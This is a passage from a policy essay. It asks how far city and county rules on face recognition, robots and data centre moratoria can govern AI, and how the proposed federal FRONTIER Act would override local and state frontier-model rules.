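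However, the concern behind a rule can outlast the rule. Virginia's 2022 law lets police use face recognition only for specific purposes and with software that is at least 98 per cent accurate across races and sexes in federal tests. The 2026 votes on licence plate readers are better evidence that concerns last. San Diego had signed its camera contract about three years before the council voted to end it, so novelty can't explain the objections.

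The first premise therefore seems sound for worries about surveillance and who controls a system. It is weaker for worries about faults that engineers can reduce, such as differences in error rates between races.

### Whether the rules spread upward

Local antismoking laws had, on average, no detectable effect on state laws, and states regulated companion chatbots before any city did. States were also the first to regulate frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on them, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override much of what those laws require.

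The bill also seems to borrow from state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses almost the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Rules on advanced AI may well be spreading from the states to the federal government, but city ordinances had no obvious part in this.

Local rules plausibly matter indirectly, by prompting higher governments to act. A burst of them is a reason to expect a state to respond, but a poor guide to what the state will do. California followed three of its cities in restricting face recognition, while Florida stopped its cities from banning delivery robots.

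### What made local action possible

Councils found it easiest to act when a machine was visible to residents, stayed in one place, had an identifiable operator and caused harm that neighbours could see. Houston's doll shop and Amazon's drone depots had most of these features. Delivery robots move around, but on pavements that the city controls.

| Feature | Frontier model reached over the internet | Humanoid robot on the pavement | Data centre |
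|---|---|---|---|
| Visible machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed place | No | No, but it uses the city's pavements | Yes |
| Identifiable operator | Usually the developer | Yes, if the city requires permits | Usually, though confidentiality agreements can hide the company |
| Harm residents can see | Rarely | Collisions and blocked paths, but not data collection | Noise, but not the effects of the models inside |

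A frontier model has only one of the four, a known developer. If a resident of Boise, Idaho, asks a model for help with a cyberattack, the city has no building to inspect and no permit to refuse, and the victims may live on another continent. Because the city knows who the developer is, it can still sue, as Baltimore did over Grok's images, or set conditions when it buys AI for its own departments.

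Mushkani (2026) argues for the second option in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis based on studies in Montreal. Mushkani proposes contracts that let a city audit the AI systems it uses to plan public spaces and that require new approval after major changes. These conditions could also apply to a general-purpose model, but they would cover only the city's own use of it.

A humanoid robot is much closer to the cases councils already know. A council could limit its speed, hours and numbers, and require insurance. State laws written for small wheeled machines might not cover it. Virginia's 2017 law, for example, applied to robots of up to 50 pounds, and an adult-sized humanoid would probably weigh more. Cities with the necessary authority might therefore act first, as Glendale did, until legislatures create a new category.

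The city's power would still not extend to the robot's software. If one model controlled thousands of robots and an update made them all worse at noticing small children, a council could order the local robots off the pavement but would be unlikely to find the fault beforehand. Waymo's trouble with construction zones was a problem of this kind, and the state acted on it rather than a city.

The third premise therefore holds fairly well for humanoid robots but poorly for models that people use through a screen. The best argument for the premise is that models need buildings, and cities have a great deal of power over buildings.

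### Data centres

Local restrictions on data centres have multiplied in 2026, though the counts differ. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a tally of more than 54 local moratoria in May. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted temporary and permanent measures since 2023, the vast majority enacted in 2026. By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The first two tallies must define a restriction differently, because the total can't plausibly have grown from 54 to 300 in about a month. Miklian's inventory also dates most restrictions to 2026, so the growth is real.

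By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that these moratoria are often short freezes while officials update zoning rules. Memphis's council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5 on 20 October. Some places have gone further. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September, and Prince William County, Virginia, moved to end "by-right" building, which lets a developer build without a special vote, as Urbano (2026) reported in *Data Centers*.

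Voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November 2026, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). These votes are stronger evidence of public opinion than testimony at council hearings, because far more people take part. But the places that hold them are probably those where data centres are already controversial.

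Officials mostly object to data centers for the reasons they would give against any large industrial site. A draft Memphis law mentions electricity demand, backup generators, water, noise, traffic and air quality, and Marshalltown, Iowa, gave a similar list when it adopted a four-month pause in August. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* found that opponents commonly cited utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers", a term that refers to a building's size rather than what its computers do, although the city had no applications for one. The council approved the moratorium on 10 November.

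On their face, these rules use land-use power to restrict data centres, not AI itself. But the stated reasons may be incomplete, because land-use law gives councils an incentive to talk about noise and water, much as federal aviation law does with drone depots. A member who fears AI therefore has good reason not to mention it. Campaigners are sometimes more open about AI. An Indiana group wants a statewide moratorium on large data centres that power AI, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt new AI data centres until legislation protects workers, consumers and the environment. Few observers expect it to pass.

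Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) gives its total for the second quarter of 2025 as 20 projects worth some $96 billion. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* gives the total for the first quarter of 2026 as at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. These totals combine blocked and delayed projects and don't show how many involved a zoning refusal. In an earlier two-year count, $18 billion of projects were blocked and $46 billion were delayed.

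The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data centre construction, finds that moratoria have done much less. Its October audit found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity inside areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, seemed likely to face a delay. The firm projects that 38 gigawatts will come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that many projects already had legal protection or did not need the affected permit until after the pause ended.

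The two sets of figures can both be roughly right, because Data Center Watch includes projects that met any kind of opposition, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria. Refusing a particular project may therefore matter more than a general pause. Pauses also have less effect because of where they apply. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that metropolitan areas have adopted most of the bans, while two-thirds of new facilities are heading for rural areas.

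State decisions have more effect. New York launched the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. SemiAnalysis expects Texas to account for nearly 30 per cent of the capacity the country adds in 2028. Texas stopped issuing some environmental permits on 21 September 2026, and Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. These decisions support the second premise better than anything in the record on robots, although states also had their own reasons to worry about the electricity grid.

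Even a successful refusal does little to limit what a model can do. The developer can build in another county, and residents of the town that refused can still use the model or be harmed by someone else's use of it. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power could slow AI development, but the 2026 outcomes are far from that.

### Federal bills and local rules

Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws and were circulating new wording in November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress has passed none of these proposals. A June 2026 draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal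 government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the clearest guide to what a federal override might cover. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in a House committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Smith (2026), *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Any bill they pass would still have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity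 for a Sensible Approach*).

Section 9 of the bill would stop "any State or political subdivision", which includes cities and counties, from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk from frontier models. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on how people use and deploy AI, and laws protecting children.

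Suppose Boise lifted its moratorium and allowed a data centre on two conditions. The building would have to stay below a noise limit, and any company training a frontier model there would have to publish an assessment of its catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would override the second condition but not the noise limit. It would also leave in place Glendale's cap on robots, San Francisco's ban on police face recognition and nearly all the other rules that cities have passed, because they concern where machines go or what the city's own staff may use.

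That reading depends on the sponsors' summary. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that drafting flaws could extend the override to laws on the harm AI does to patients and consumers. The Senate draft and the June proposal could reach further, since both targeted state AI laws more broadly.

### Uniform rules or local experiment

The case for uniform national rules is strongest for frontier models because each is largely the same product everywhere. If one state requires a change in how a developer trains its model, the change affects users in every other state, who had no vote on it. Catastrophic risks also cross boundaries, so a city that required costly safeguards would face much of the political backlash while most of the benefit went elsewhere. A national regulator can also do things that no council could. Under the FRONTIER Act,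 licensed independent verifiers would have access to the largest developers' unredacted records, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office adds that a single standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. That argument is weaker for now, because the summary names only three state laws on frontier safety and describes them as closely related. The bill's heavier duties also fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. These companies can afford to comply with three similar laws, though they might not be able to afford complying with fifty different ones.

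The first argument for local experiment is that Congress is slow. It has long failed to pass a law on driverless cars, while states and cities have tried rules and some have corrected their mistakes quickly, as Virginia did within a year. If Congress writes a single national rule and gets it wrong, there are no other rules to compare it with. The FRONTIER Act would probably look different if California had not legislated first.

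Experiments also have to produce evidence, and the local record on this is weak. New Orleans, for example, gave its council incomplete reports. A developer would probably apply one state's requirement for a frontier model everywhere, so the experiment would not stay local. Local trials work best for kerbs, noise and police equipment, where the effects mostly stay in the city and a neighbouring city can serve as a comparison.

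Section 9 divides authority in roughly that way, so much of the dispute is about timing. Carson objects that the override would take effect immediately, while the system of independent verifiers would take years to set up, and that the override has no expiry date. The June proposal's three-year limit would have met the second objection. Congress could meet the first by delaying the override until the verifiers are operating, but developers would then have to comply with the state laws for longer.
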